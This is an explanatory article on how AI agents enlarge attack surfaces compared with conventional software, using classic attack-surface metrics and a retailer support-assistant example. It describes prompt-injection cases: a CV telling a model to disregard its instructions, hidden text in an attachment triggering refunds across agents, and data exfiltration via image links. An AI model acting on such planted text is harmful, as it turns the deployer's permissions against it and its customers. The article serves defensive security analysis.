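# Attack surfaces of AI systems compared with those of conventional software

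## What an attack surface is and what an AI deployment consists of

The attack surface of a system is the set of ways an adversary can get into it and do damage. A web server with two open network ports and one administrator account has a smaller attack surface than the same server with ten open ports and a guest login. Engineers have used the idea since the early 2000s to compare operating systems, servers and business applications.

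Many organisations have since connected language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, to their mail, files, databases and payment systems. Some of these models run as AI agents, which choose and carry out actions in a loop to reach a goal. As the US standards institute NIST (2025) points out, AI is software, so it inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain. Its development also adds new dependencies, such as collected data and models that third parties have trained. Distinguishing the inherited exposure from the new exposure requires a definition of attack surface that fits both AI and conventional software. The definitions in use come from work on Windows and web servers.

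### Comparing two versions of Windows

In 2003 Microsoft was a year into a company-wide effort to make its products more secure, but neither the company nor its customers had a good way to tell whether it was working. Howard, Pincus and Wing addressed this problem in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. At the time, people usually measured security by counting either bugs in the code or mentions of the product in public vulnerability bulletins. A bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs, perhaps including the one an attacker will use, and gives trivial bugs the same weight as disastrous ones. A bulletin count ignores how the owner has set the system up, such as whether the vulnerable feature is switched on.

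Their alternative was to count opportunities for attack, which they sorted along three dimensions:

- **Targets and enablers.** A target is a process or a piece of data that the adversary wants to control. An enabler is anything else the adversary uses on the way there.
- **Channels and protocols.** Channels are the connections through which the adversary reaches the target, and protocols are the rules for communicating over them.
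- **Access rights.** These determine who may do what to each process, file or channel.

More targets, more channels or more generous rights make a larger surface.

One of their worked examples shows that a bug count misses how many ways an attacker can reach a bug and which settings the attack depends on. In February 2002 Microsoft announced a flaw in the Windows component that displayed web pages. The component failed to check the length of certain embedded objects, and an overlong one could run an attacker's code with the rights of the logged-in user. An attacker could exploit the flaw by luring someone to a web page, with a web connection as the channel and the browser as an enabler. The attacker could also exploit the same flaw by sending the content by email, through a mail connection and the mail program. Both attacks required a particular Windows option to be on, so an administrator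 could have blocked them without fixing the bug.

Howard and colleagues extended a scoring method that Howard had already applied to seven versions of Windows, adding three features to the original 17 that attackers were likely to exploit. They then scored five versions. Each open network socket added 1.0 to the score. Each installed service added 0.4, plus 0.8 if it ran by default and 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed scored 598.3, and Windows 2000, which shipped with the web server already running, scored 342.2. Windows Server 2003 scored lower still, and turning on its web server raised the score only slightly. Following Microsoft's checklists for locking down the older systems reduced the score to 395.4 for NT 4.0 and 305.1 for Windows 2000.

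These numbers agree with what happened in the field. The Code Red and Nimda worms were a far greater danger to NT 4.0 machines with the web server than to those without it, and Code Red did not infect machines in the locked-down configurations. But the weights came from one expert's judgement, and the supporting evidence was largely anecdotal. Howard and colleagues thought the separate counts more informative than the total, because the total adds up unlike things. A system with many open sockets and few accounts can get the same score as one with few sockets and many accounts. They also warned against using the scores to rank Windows against Linux, since the relevant features and the likely attackers differ.

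That warning applies to AI. Analysts can use this method to compare the same business system before and after someone adds a model to it, but not to show that AI systems as a class are less secure than conventional software.

### Entry points, channels and untrusted data

Wing and Pratyusa Manadhata later tried Howard's approach on four versions of Linux. They found no systematic way to choose the features or the weights, which took an expert in the particular operating system. So Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, started from the movement of data, because an adversary has to send data into a system or get data out of it to attack it. They defined the attack surface as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M is the set of entry and exit points, C is the set of channels and I is the set of untrusted data items.

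An entry point is a function through which data comes in from outside. On a web server, the functions that handle visitors' requests and the functions that read configuration files are direct entry points. A function that calls another server is also one, because the answer it receives is data from outside. Functions that receive outside data through other functions are indirect entry points. For example, the request handler may pass a visitor's login details to an authentication module, which makes the module an indirect entry point.

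Exit points are where data leaves the system, such as a function that writes to a log file. Channels are the means of connecting to the system, such as network sockets. An untrusted data item is stored data that both the system and an attacker can access, such as a file, a cookie or a database record. An attacker can write something there today that the system will read next week.

All three sets depend on the system's surroundings, which Manadhata and Wing model as an adversary, a shared data store and the other systems that the system communicates with. In the same surroundings, system A has a larger attack surface than system B if each of A's three sets contains everything in B's and at least one contains something more. They prove that, if everything else is equal, every potential attack on B is then also a potential attack on A, and A is open to others as well. Often neither system's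 sets contain all of the other's, so they weight each item in the sets by its damage potential-effort ratio, which is the harm it allows divided by the access an attacker must first obtain.

The size of a system's attack surface does not measure how many flaws the system has. A "potential attack" in the proof is any sequence of actions in which data crosses the system's boundary, and most such sequences do no harm. A server with two hundred carefully written functions open to the internet has a large attack surface but may have no exploitable vulnerability, while a small program with a single entry point may have a severe one. With a large surface, an attacker can probably reach whatever flaws exist with less effort and do more damage with them. Since nobody can predict where the flaws are, Manadhata and Wing assume for the purpose of measurement that every function has one. This deliberately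 pessimistic assumption makes the measure useful before anyone has found a bug, which is when most organisations deploy an AI agent.

### Identity, permission and the confused deputy

A system's attack surface describes how data gets in and out. How much harm an attack does depends largely on whom the system identifies as the source of a request and what it then allows. The standard vocabulary for this goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial written when users had begun to share computers.

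An identity is the entity to which a system grants access and which it holds accountable for actions. It usually belongs to a person, but it can also belong to a program, such as the account that a nightly backup job logs in with. Security teams call a program's identity a non-human identity. Authentication is checking that a requester has the identity they claim, for example by asking for a password. A permission is a particular form of access. In an airline example from Saltzer and Schroeder, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list. The airline might want to withhold that list from the reservation agent so that police requests for it go to someone senior.

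An access token is a digital credential that lets whoever holds it use a service with set permissions. For example, a photo-printing website can hold a token that lets it read a customer's online album without needing the customer's password. The 1975 glossary contains a forerunner, the "capability", an unforgeable ticket that proves its bearer may use a given object. Most modern tokens are strings of characters that can be copied even if they can't be forged, and a thief with a copy can often use it just as the owner would.

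Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the classic wording of least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their example is the military need-to-know rule. The principle limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and leaves fewer programs to investigate when something goes wrong. Howard and his co-authors treated tightening access rights to shrink an attack surface as a special case of least privilege.

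Least privilege does not solve everything. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the best-known illustration, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave that name to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and this destroyed the billing data.

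The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the company and the customer, and no way to indicate which one a given action relied on. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them.

Granting the compiler fewer permissions would have only partly fixed Tymshare's problem. If the compiler had been allowed to write only to the statistics file, the billing file would have been safe, but a customer could still have named the statistics file and overwritten it. Hardy's remedy was to combine a file's name and the right to write to it in a single capability. The compiler would use the company's capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, and customers could not hand over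 a right they did not have.

### A customer-support assistant

An ordinary AI deployment might be a retailer's customer-support assistant that reads tickets, retrieves pages from the company's internal wiki, sends email and issues refunds. A customer might report that a kettle arrived broken.

The retailer's software assembles an input for the model. It begins with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions describing the assistant's job, and adds the text of the ticket. It may also add entries from the agent's memory, which are notes saved in one session for use in later ones, such as a record that this customer prefers to be contacted by email. Then, in the retrieval step, the software converts the ticket into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with one for every passage in the wiki, and adds the closest matches to the input, which here would include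 the page on damaged goods. The indexed collection of wiki passages is the retrieval store.

The software sends all of this to the model, which another company, the provider, probably built. Typically a provider trains a model on text from across the internet, tunes it with smaller sets of examples and ratings from people, and then either publishes the model file or, as in this case, runs the model on its own computers and charges for access. The retailer has no practical way to inspect the training data. Gateway software often sits between the retailer's software and the model. It forwards requests to one or more providers, records usage and stores the providers' access keys.

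The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund. A separate program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the ticket is closed. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such agents, describes the same loop of planning, choosing a tool, running it and updating the stored state. The retailer may have written some of the tools itself. Others come from MCP servers, which are programs that provide tools or data to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Staff may also have installed agent skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and sometimes code, for instance one for handling courier claims. The deployment also needs credentials, in the form of access tokens and keys, to use the mail system and the payment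 service, because both require authentication.

Dehghantanha's survey identifies a trusted core of components whose compromise undermines everything else. This core includes the model's internal parameters, the system prompt, the software that runs the tools, the storage for secrets and the system that indexes private documents. It excludes incoming messages, outside content and tool results. The survey also treats the model as an untrusted generator of code, whose output something else must check before it takes effect, because the retailer's model can produce a harmful command even if nobody has tampered with it.

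Prompt injection, the most discussed way to manipulate an honest model, means getting the model to follow instructions that an attacker has put in its input. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to disregard its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The developer meant the CV as data to assess, but the model receives it in the same text as the developer's instructions and may act on either.

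The injection is direct when the attacker uses the system and types in the instructions. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or that CV. The support assistant reads tickets on the retailer's behalf, so an instruction planted in a ticket is indirect injection. If the assistant follows that instruction and pays out a refund, the result looks much like Hardy's billing file, because the assistant has used the retailer's permission to carry out the customer's instruction. David C accordingly calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

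Under the 2011 definition, the function that takes in tickets and the function that receives the model's reply from the provider are both entry points. The email and refund functions are exit points. The stored tickets are untrusted data items because customers write them. The wiki pages are not untrusted data items if only employees can read and edit the wiki, since an outside attacker has no access to it. But if the wiki imports the text of resolved tickets, its pages are untrusted too, because they include text that customers wrote.

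The retailer presumably had a help-desk program before it had an assistant, and that program had packages, accounts and suppliers. The comparison should therefore focus on what the assistant adds under each of five headings.

| Subject | The help-desk program alone | What the assistant adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Operating system, database, software packages | The model, MCP servers, skills, gateway software |
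| Identities | Staff logins, an account for sending mail | A non-human identity with tokens for the wiki, mail and payments |
| Permissions | Each employee's right to view records or approve refunds | The assistant's own right to search the wiki, send email and issue refunds |
| Suppliers | Hosting company, software vendors, payment processor | The model provider, outside operators of MCP servers, authors of skills |
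| Data | Tickets and customer records that employees read | The same tickets as input to a model; training data, the retrieval store and memory |

The five headings overlap. A break-in at an MCP server that connects the assistant to the payment service would involve four of them: the server is a dependency, the company running it is a supplier, the token stored on it belongs to an identity, and the limits on that token fall under permissions.

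*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a scenario with a chain of this sort in a deployment much like the retailer's. An organisation runs an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation connects a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps using earlier authorisation decisions, so it can call sensitive account functions that should require a new check for every request. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

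The scenario is hypothetical, and little of it is specific to AI. The attacker never needs to inject a prompt. The failures are an unvetted supplier, excessive permissions and a stale access check. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder were already advising designers to be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an authority check.

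## Theory: what changes when software can take instructions from text

Unlike the attack in the agencies' scenario, some attacks on the retailer's assistant depend on the language model, because they start with a sentence that an ordinary help-desk program would only have stored and displayed. Measuring the attack surface before and after the retailer adds the model helps show where such a sentence has an effect.

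### Adding up an attack surface

Manadhata and Wing turn their weights into a measurement by adding up the damage potential-effort ratios of functions, channels and data items separately. If der(x) is the ratio for resource x, the measurement consists of three sums:

⟨ Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d) ⟩

The sums run over the entry and exit points m, the channels c and the untrusted data items d.

Analysts estimate damage potential and effort from attributes they can look up. A function's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, since an attacker who takes over the function gains that privilege. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, because a connection that carries raw bytes gives an attacker more freedom than one that accepts only calls in a set form. A data item's damage potential depends on its type. For example, a file can contain code that the machine will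 run, while an entry in the Windows registry, a store of settings, cannot. Analysts estimate effort from the resource's access rights. Manadhata and Wing divide damage potential by effort because an attacker may work harder for a privilege that gives access to many more functions.

Their theorem that a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks has a short proof. Suppose version 2 of a program has one more function than version 1 and is otherwise identical. Any sequence of actions possible against version 1 is also possible against version 2, because everything it used is still there. At least one sequence uses the new function, so it is possible only against version 2. Therefore attacks(version 2) ⊃ attacks(version 1), meaning that the set of attacks on version 2 contains every attack on version 1 and at least one more.

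A related theorem covers two versions with the same functions, where one function is more damaging or easier to reach in the second version. Then attacks(version 2) ⊇ attacks(version 1), meaning that every attack on version 1 also works on version 2, but there might not be any new ones. Both results are relevant to the support assistant, because it adds functions, such as the one that receives the model's reply, and makes the retailer's existing refund and email functions easier for outsiders to trigger.

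The "otherwise identical" condition is strict. If the retailer removes an old web form when it adds the assistant, neither version's attack surface contains the other's, so the theorem can't be used to compare them.

There is some evidence that the measurement tracks security in ordinary software. Manadhata and Wing examined patches to open-source programs, including the Firefox browser and the file server ProFTPD, and found that most patches lowered the program's score. They also found that ProFTPD scored better on functions than Wu-FTPD, an older server that ProFTPD's developers had set out to improve on. These programs have a fixed list of functions, each with a known privilege, which makes them easier to score than an agent.

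### Text as something a program runs

The 2011 method gives a data item more weight if it can contain code. This idea goes back to a 2003 paper by Howard and colleagues, who called data that some program will interpret "executables". They called the interpreting program an eval function, and listed browsers, mail programs, databases and scripting engines as examples. A carrier is the data that an executable travels inside, such as an email message. In a typical worm or virus attack, the attacker sends an executable to the target machine inside a carrier, a program there extracts it, and an eval function runs it. Measuring an attack surface therefore involves counting the eval functions that could do damage and the carriers that could deliver executables to them.

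The help-desk program saves a ticket containing the words "refund this order" and shows it to an employee, so the ticket is not an executable. Once the retailer connects a model with tools, the same words may trigger a refund. The ticket is then the carrier, and the planted instruction is the executable. The eval function is the model together with the program that runs its tools, since both are needed to cause the side effect.

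Howard and colleagues translated some everyday security advice into these terms. Turning off macros, which are small programs inside office documents, removes an eval function for one type of data. Blocking email attachments keeps executables away from an eval function. Both precautions depend on software recognising a macro or an attachment by its format. But no format distinguishes an instruction in English from a complaint. The retailer also can't stop the model from interpreting text, because it bought the model to do that.

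Text given to an agent is something like a program that runs only with a certain probability. A computer generally runs any valid program it receives, but a model may follow a planted instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Software could mistakenly run data as instructions long before there were language models. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type a piece of SQL that changes what the command does. Attackers have used this technique, called SQL injection, for nearly thirty years to read or alter whole databases. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy because he thought both attacks came from mixing trusted and untrusted content (Willison, 2025, *The lethal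 trifecta for AI agents*).

In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that the same remedy will work. A database engine distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. Developers use this distinction in parameterised queries, where they send the command with blanks in it and the visitor's input separately to fill them. The engine then never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains.

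A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train the model to give their own instructions priority, or mark which passages are data. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. They can make an attack harder, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

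This argument is about how current models work and does not prove that no future design could keep instructions and data apart. Experiments so far support the argument. Willison's later post *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a test in which attackers who could adapt their methods got past all 12 published defences they tried. The history of SQL injection is also a reason for caution. Although SQL injection has a complete fix, attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the flaw became known, and safe defaults became common only after years of breaches.

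If a model will sometimes follow the wrong instruction, the designer has to limit the consequences. David C recommends safeguards in the ordinary software around the model. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, while a customer's ticket is in its input, the support assistant could look up that customer's order and request a refund, but could not approve one.

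The rule resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler, which was to use the customer's authority for the customer's file. A model cannot reliably track who supplied each sentence, as Hardy's compiler could with file names, but the rule does not require it to, because the surrounding software reduces the privileges for the whole task.

### The support assistant in numbers

A small calculation with illustrative weights shows how the assistant changes the attack surface. It covers two functions, issuing refunds and sending email, and two data items, a ticket that anyone can write and a wiki page that only staff can edit. The wiki page counts because an attacker with a stolen staff login could edit it. Privilege is 5 for issuing refunds, 3 for sending email and 1 for inert text, which nothing acts on. Effort is 1 if anyone can use the resource and 3 if an attacker must first obtain a staff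 login.

| Version of the system | Functions | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Help-desk program alone | 5/3 + 3/3 = 2.67 | 1/1 + 1/3 = 1.33 |
| Assistant issues refunds and sends email | 5/1 + 3/1 = 8 | 5/1 + 5/3 = 6.67 |
| Assistant sends email, only staff issue refunds | 5/3 + 3/1 = 4.67 | 3/1 + 3/3 = 4 |

Before the retailer adds the assistant, an attacker needs a staff login to use either function, and the software doesn't take instructions from the ticket or the wiki page. Afterwards, an outsider can trigger both functions by writing text that the model reads, so the effort for each falls from 3 to 1. The damage potential of the ticket and the page rises to 5, because text in either could lead to a refund. When the retailer returns refunds to staff, the refund function goes back to 5/3, and the most damage planted text can do is cause the assistant to send an email.

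This calculation adapts Manadhata and Wing's metric in two places. They measure the effort to use a function by the access rights required to call it. Only the assistant's own account may call the refund function, so an analyst who applied their method strictly would conclude that an attacker had to take over that account, and the function's score would hardly change. The calculation instead uses the effort needed to supply text that could cause the call. They also base a data item's damage potential on its file type, whereas the calculation uses the highest privilege that the item's text could cause the software to exercise. For simplicity, it leaves out the new functions and the channels, including the new connection to the model provider.

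The sizes of the increases mean little. The score for functions triples because the example sets staff effort at three times an outsider's, and the score for data rises fivefold because it sets a refund at five times the value of inert text. The table is more useful for locating the change. The refund function and the ticket already existed, and the assistant connected them.

The calculation also makes the old system look safer than it was, because it treats a ticket as inert. A customer could always falsely claim in a ticket that a kettle had arrived broken and persuade an employee to pay. The metric covers only software, so it leaves out the employee's judgement, which was part of the retailer's protection and is now partly replaced by the assistant.

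### What the measurement leaves out

Manadhata and Wing acknowledge that the exact weights are subjective and depend on the system. If the retailer valued the refund privilege at 50 instead of 5, returning refunds to staff would reduce the score for functions from 53 to 19.67, a fall of 63% compared with 42% under the original weights. The score will fall with any sensible weights, but two analysts could disagree widely about how much it falls and whether the improvement justifies the extra work for staff.

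The metric also compares only similar systems in the same environment, such as two versions of one program or two mail servers. Adding an assistant makes this condition harder to meet, because the model provider and the operators of tool servers are new parts of the environment. An analyst can address this by including them in the environment of both versions and noting that the old version never communicates with them.

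Sums can also understate rare, severe dangers. Manadhata and Wing give the example of a system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and another with a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first system scores higher, although it is intuitively safer. They did not expect such cases among similar systems, but agents could easily produce them. One version of an agent may have dozens of tools that look things up, and the next may have a single tool that runs any command on the company's servers.

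The largest omission is probability. The full risk from a system's functions is Σ p(m) × der(m), where p(m) is the probability that function m has a vulnerability an attacker can exploit. The sums for channels and data have the same form. Manadhata and Wing pessimistically assume that every function has a flaw, which sets all these probabilities to 1.

For prompt injection, p has a somewhat different meaning. A flaw in conventional code is either present or absent, and an attacker who finds one can usually exploit it repeatedly. With a model, p is closer to the chance that a given attempt succeeds, and attackers may be able to make many attempts. If a planted instruction worked 1% of the time and attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 tickets would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that rejects a message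 once may well reject it every time. But attackers can raise their chances by improving their wording as they go.

Different kinds of evidence help estimate different parts of this formula. Experimenters who attack a system repeatedly and count their successes can estimate p for one model, one set of attacks and one set-up. Researchers who scan deployed systems can count resources, such as tool servers open to the internet, but usually can't tell how many an attack would compromise. Case reports describe whole attacks from entry to damage, but only those that someone noticed and chose to publish.

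### Dependencies chosen at run time

An analyst must list what is on an attack surface before measuring it. For conventional software, much of that list exists before the program runs. For example, a developer who uses numpy, a popular Python mathematics package, names it in the code, and the installer selects a specific file that others can check for tampering.

Shiqi Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies for Agentic Supply Chain Runtime*, argue that agents acquire many of their dependencies while they work. In the paper's example, an agent booking travel to a conference in Berlin searches the web for nearby hotels and finds a blog that mentions a corporate discount available through an outside service. The agent then downloads and runs a Python package that the blog recommends. When the company deployed the agent, nobody had vetted the search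 results, the blog or the package, and nobody could have known that the agent would use them.

In this account, anyone who can write something the agent is likely to read becomes a supplier at run time. An attacker only needs to publish a blog post, without breaking into the company, the model provider or the network between them. Dependencies between conventional packages form a chain that ends somewhere, but an agent's dependencies can form loops, because its output may go into a document or memory that it later reads as input. A planted instruction can therefore survive after its original source is gone.

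Yang and colleagues draw the contrast with conventional software too sharply. Web browsers have long fetched and run code from unvetted sites, and Howard and colleagues already counted support for ActiveX, a Microsoft technology for running downloaded components inside web pages, as part of the Windows attack surface. The change is in how software selects a dependency and what can be one. A browser runs what a page marks as code, whereas the travel agent acts on a recommendation in prose because the model judges it relevant to the task.

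How much of this applies to an organisation depends on the permissions it grants. The retailer can give its assistant a fixed list of tools and forbid it to install anything, which makes its tools about as predictable as ordinary packages. But it can't determine in advance what the tickets will contain. The 2011 measurement therefore still works for the tools, but when applied to retrieved text, its result may be out of date by the next search.

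### The shortest path to a privileged action

Dehghantanha and his co-author Sajad Homayoun propose a measure that looks at connections instead of adding up resources. They draw the system as a graph, with a node for each stage of processing and an arrow wherever one stage can influence the next. Privilege-escalation distance is the number of arrows on the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

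PED = min dist(u, π), for u in U and π in Π

U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π is the set of privileged actions. A longer distance is supposed to mean that an attacker faces more barriers.

For the support assistant, the path runs from the ticket to the model, then to the tool-running program, then to the refund, a distance of 3. If an employee must approve each refund, the distance is 4. This agrees with common sense, and unlike a sum, it draws attention to the link between the ticket and the refund. However, if the employee counts as a stage, the old help-desk system appears less safe than the assistant, because its path ran from ticket to employee to refund, a distance of only 2.

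The problem is that every arrow counts as one step by default, whether the stage behind it is a sceptical employee or a program that passes everything on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), describes a hypothetical case that shows how misleading this can be. An Indian revenue department handles citizens' grievances with three agents. An intake agent summarises each complaint, a department agent drafts a response, and an action agent can pay refunds of up to 5,000 rupees. Someone submits a scanned attachment with text that the model can read but people can't see, stating that the matter was settled in the citizen's favour and calling for a refund.

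The intake agent includes this in its summary. The department agent treats the summary as part of the official file and requests the refund, which the action agent can pay. Using three agents instead of one makes the path longer, but none of them stops the instruction. The instruction even becomes more credible along the way, because the final request comes from another agent in the system rather than from a stranger's attachment.

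Dehghantanha and Homayoun allow arrows to have different weights, which would help if someone had measured how often each stage stops an attack. They also assume that the graph is fixed for each deployment, which would no longer be true once the Berlin travel agent installed a package. Because the distance is a minimum, it stays the same when a company adds ten more paths of equal length. The measure is best for checking whether a proposed safeguard lies on the route an attacker would take.

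### Whether the additions multiply

Combining tools can create risks that neither a sum nor a shortest path captures. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that an agent adds tools, memory, credentials and links to other agents, and claim that the attack surface "grows with the product of the additions rather than their sum". They offer no derivation, but they give an example: a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email may each be harmless alone, but together they allow an attacker to steal files.

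The claim is false by Manadhata and Wing's measurement, because each new resource adds its own ratio to one of three sums. But the measurement may miss what Darapaneni and colleagues have in mind, so combinations should be counted too. To steal data through an agent by planting an instruction, an attacker needs somewhere to plant it, private data the agent can read and a way to get the data out. Suppose an agent reads two sources of outside text and three private stores, and has two ways to send data out. It has seven resources and 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible routes for stealing data. Adding a third way to send data out increases the resources to eight and the routes to 18.

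The routes therefore multiply if the agent can use any source with any store and any exit. If the retailer divides the same eight resources among isolated agents, none of which has all three kinds, there are no complete routes. Risk also does not rise in proportion to the number of routes, because an attacker needs only one that works, and the eighteenth may add little to the risk from the first seventeen.

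*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (March 2026) supports the weaker claim that the additions interact. It describes an agent that fetches outside data, writes a script to process it, and passes the result to another agent for a summary. Whether the agent has complied with company policy depends on the whole sequence, which nobody could have specified when designing the system. The paper adds that most agents in companies can't yet run code without constraints, which limits how far the example applies.

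Interactions between components also affect the security of conventional software. Howard and colleagues noted that their Windows score did not distinguish a network socket opened by a service with administrator rights from one opened by an ordinary service, because it added up sockets and services separately. But a developer usually determines which function passes data to which in conventional software, whereas in an agent the model's output can determine this, so reviewing the safety of each tool separately does not cover combinations of tools.

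### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison warned people who use agents about the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that gets the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

The third ingredient, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook. An agent can leak data by sending an email, but also by loading an image from an attacker's website, because the address it requests can contain the stolen data. A link can leak data in the same way if the user clicks it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts by June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took without changing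 the model's tendency to follow instructions.

He is more worried about people who assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol encourages them to combine tools from different sources, and no single vendor is responsible for the combination. He also distrusts products that promise to detect attacks. Their makers may advertise a 95% detection rate, which he considers a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

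The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker who gets the support assistant to pay a refund has done harm without learning any secrets. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such actions. The company advises developers to let an agent have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
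- **C:** it changes the state of something or communicates externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

Meta's main example is an assistant that manages someone's email. An attacker sends it a message with instructions to collect private emails and forward them. If the developer kept B and C, the assistant would process mail only from trusted senders, so the attacker's message would never reach the model. With A and C, it would work in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive. With A and B, it could read everything but would send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft. In Howard's terms, the developer can keep out the carrier, remove anything worth attacking from the machine, or disable the side effects.

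The retailer's assistant has all three properties. It reads customers' tickets, has access to company records, and can send email and issue refunds. Having staff issue refunds again reduced its score for functions from 8 to 4.67, but under Meta's rule the assistant still needs supervision, because it can still email private information to whoever wrote the ticket. The rule doesn't reflect the partial improvement, but it does account for a dangerous combination that the score omits, since the calculation gave each piece of text the value of the most damaging single tool.

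Willison welcomed the rule because it covered changes of state. He later updated his post to object that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads untrustworthy text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without access to anything private. Meta does warn that satisfying the rule is not sufficient protection, that users may approve requests without reading them, and that least privilege is still necessary.

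The objection matters if the retailer gives the assistant access to tickets and refunds but not to customer records. If B refers mainly to private data, the assistant has only A and C, so the rule allows it to pay refunds without supervision because of a stranger's text. If the payment service counts as a "sensitive system", the assistant has all three and needs supervision. The second reading is safer, but it makes B apply to almost any agent that can change something important. The rule then nearly amounts to requiring approval whenever an agent acts on untrusted text, which is roughly David C's position as well.

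### Inherited risk or new risk

The arguments so far have focused on the model, which some security practitioners think is the wrong place to look. In *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) attributes the danger to the access that agents inherit. Russel Van Tuyl makes the fullest case. He is a vice president at SpecterOps, a company that organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

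Van Tuyl (2026) says in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* that most organisations are building applications around somebody else's model, typically a chatbot connected to internal documents, email, customer records and cloud services. The chatbot gives an attacker a way into a chain of identities, tokens and permissions. As in attacks on companies before chatbots, the attacker compromises an identity, finds out what it can access, steals a token and moves to the next system. Van Tuyl says his firm mostly finds old mistakes. Organisations in a hurry to get value from AI connect it to everything and stop asking whether a token needs such broad permissions. He cites the Salesloft Drift breach, in which attackers relied on stolen credentials and needed no AI-specific exploit.

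A practical strength of this view is that its remedies work even if prompt injection remains unsolved. If the assistant's token allows refunds of at most £20, an attacker who steals the token and an attacker who plants an instruction face the same limit. Listing non-human identities and cutting back their permissions also protects against failures nobody has thought of yet.

Van Tuyl counts prompt injection as a real difference and compares it to social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person into helping. He adds that the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on another, so testers have to repeat attacks and record the conditions. His estimate that old mistakes predominate rests on his firm's experience, and he gives no figures. The firm specialises in identity and access, so it is perhaps more likely to find problems there, although it is also well placed to recognise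 them.

One reply is that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out. When the support assistant pays a refund because of instructions in a ticket, nobody has stolen an identity or exceeded a permission. The payment service receives the right token and a request for a refund of a permitted size. Least privilege would limit the loss, but the assistant needs some power to pay refunds, and an attacker can misuse that power.

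This is the same type of failure as Hardy's old confused deputy problem, as a defender of the inherited-risk view could point out. But part of Hardy's solution no longer works, because it required the program to match each action with the authority behind it, which a language model can't do reliably. Yang and colleagues' run-time suppliers raise a similar difficulty, since a company can't vet a supplier in advance if the agent will choose it during the task.

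Much of the disagreement comes from using "new" in different senses. We can separate these senses by asking whether an attack would still work if the agent were replaced by a conventional program with the same permissions but fixed instructions.

| Attack on the support assistant | Against a conventional program with the same permissions | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies its payment token | Works | Nothing |
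| An attacker tampers with a software package it uses | Works | Nothing |
| A ticket contains an instruction to pay a refund | Fails, because the program only stores the text | The way in |
| A tool's misleading description leads the model to choose it | Fails, because a developer has already chosen the tools | The way the system selects a dependency |

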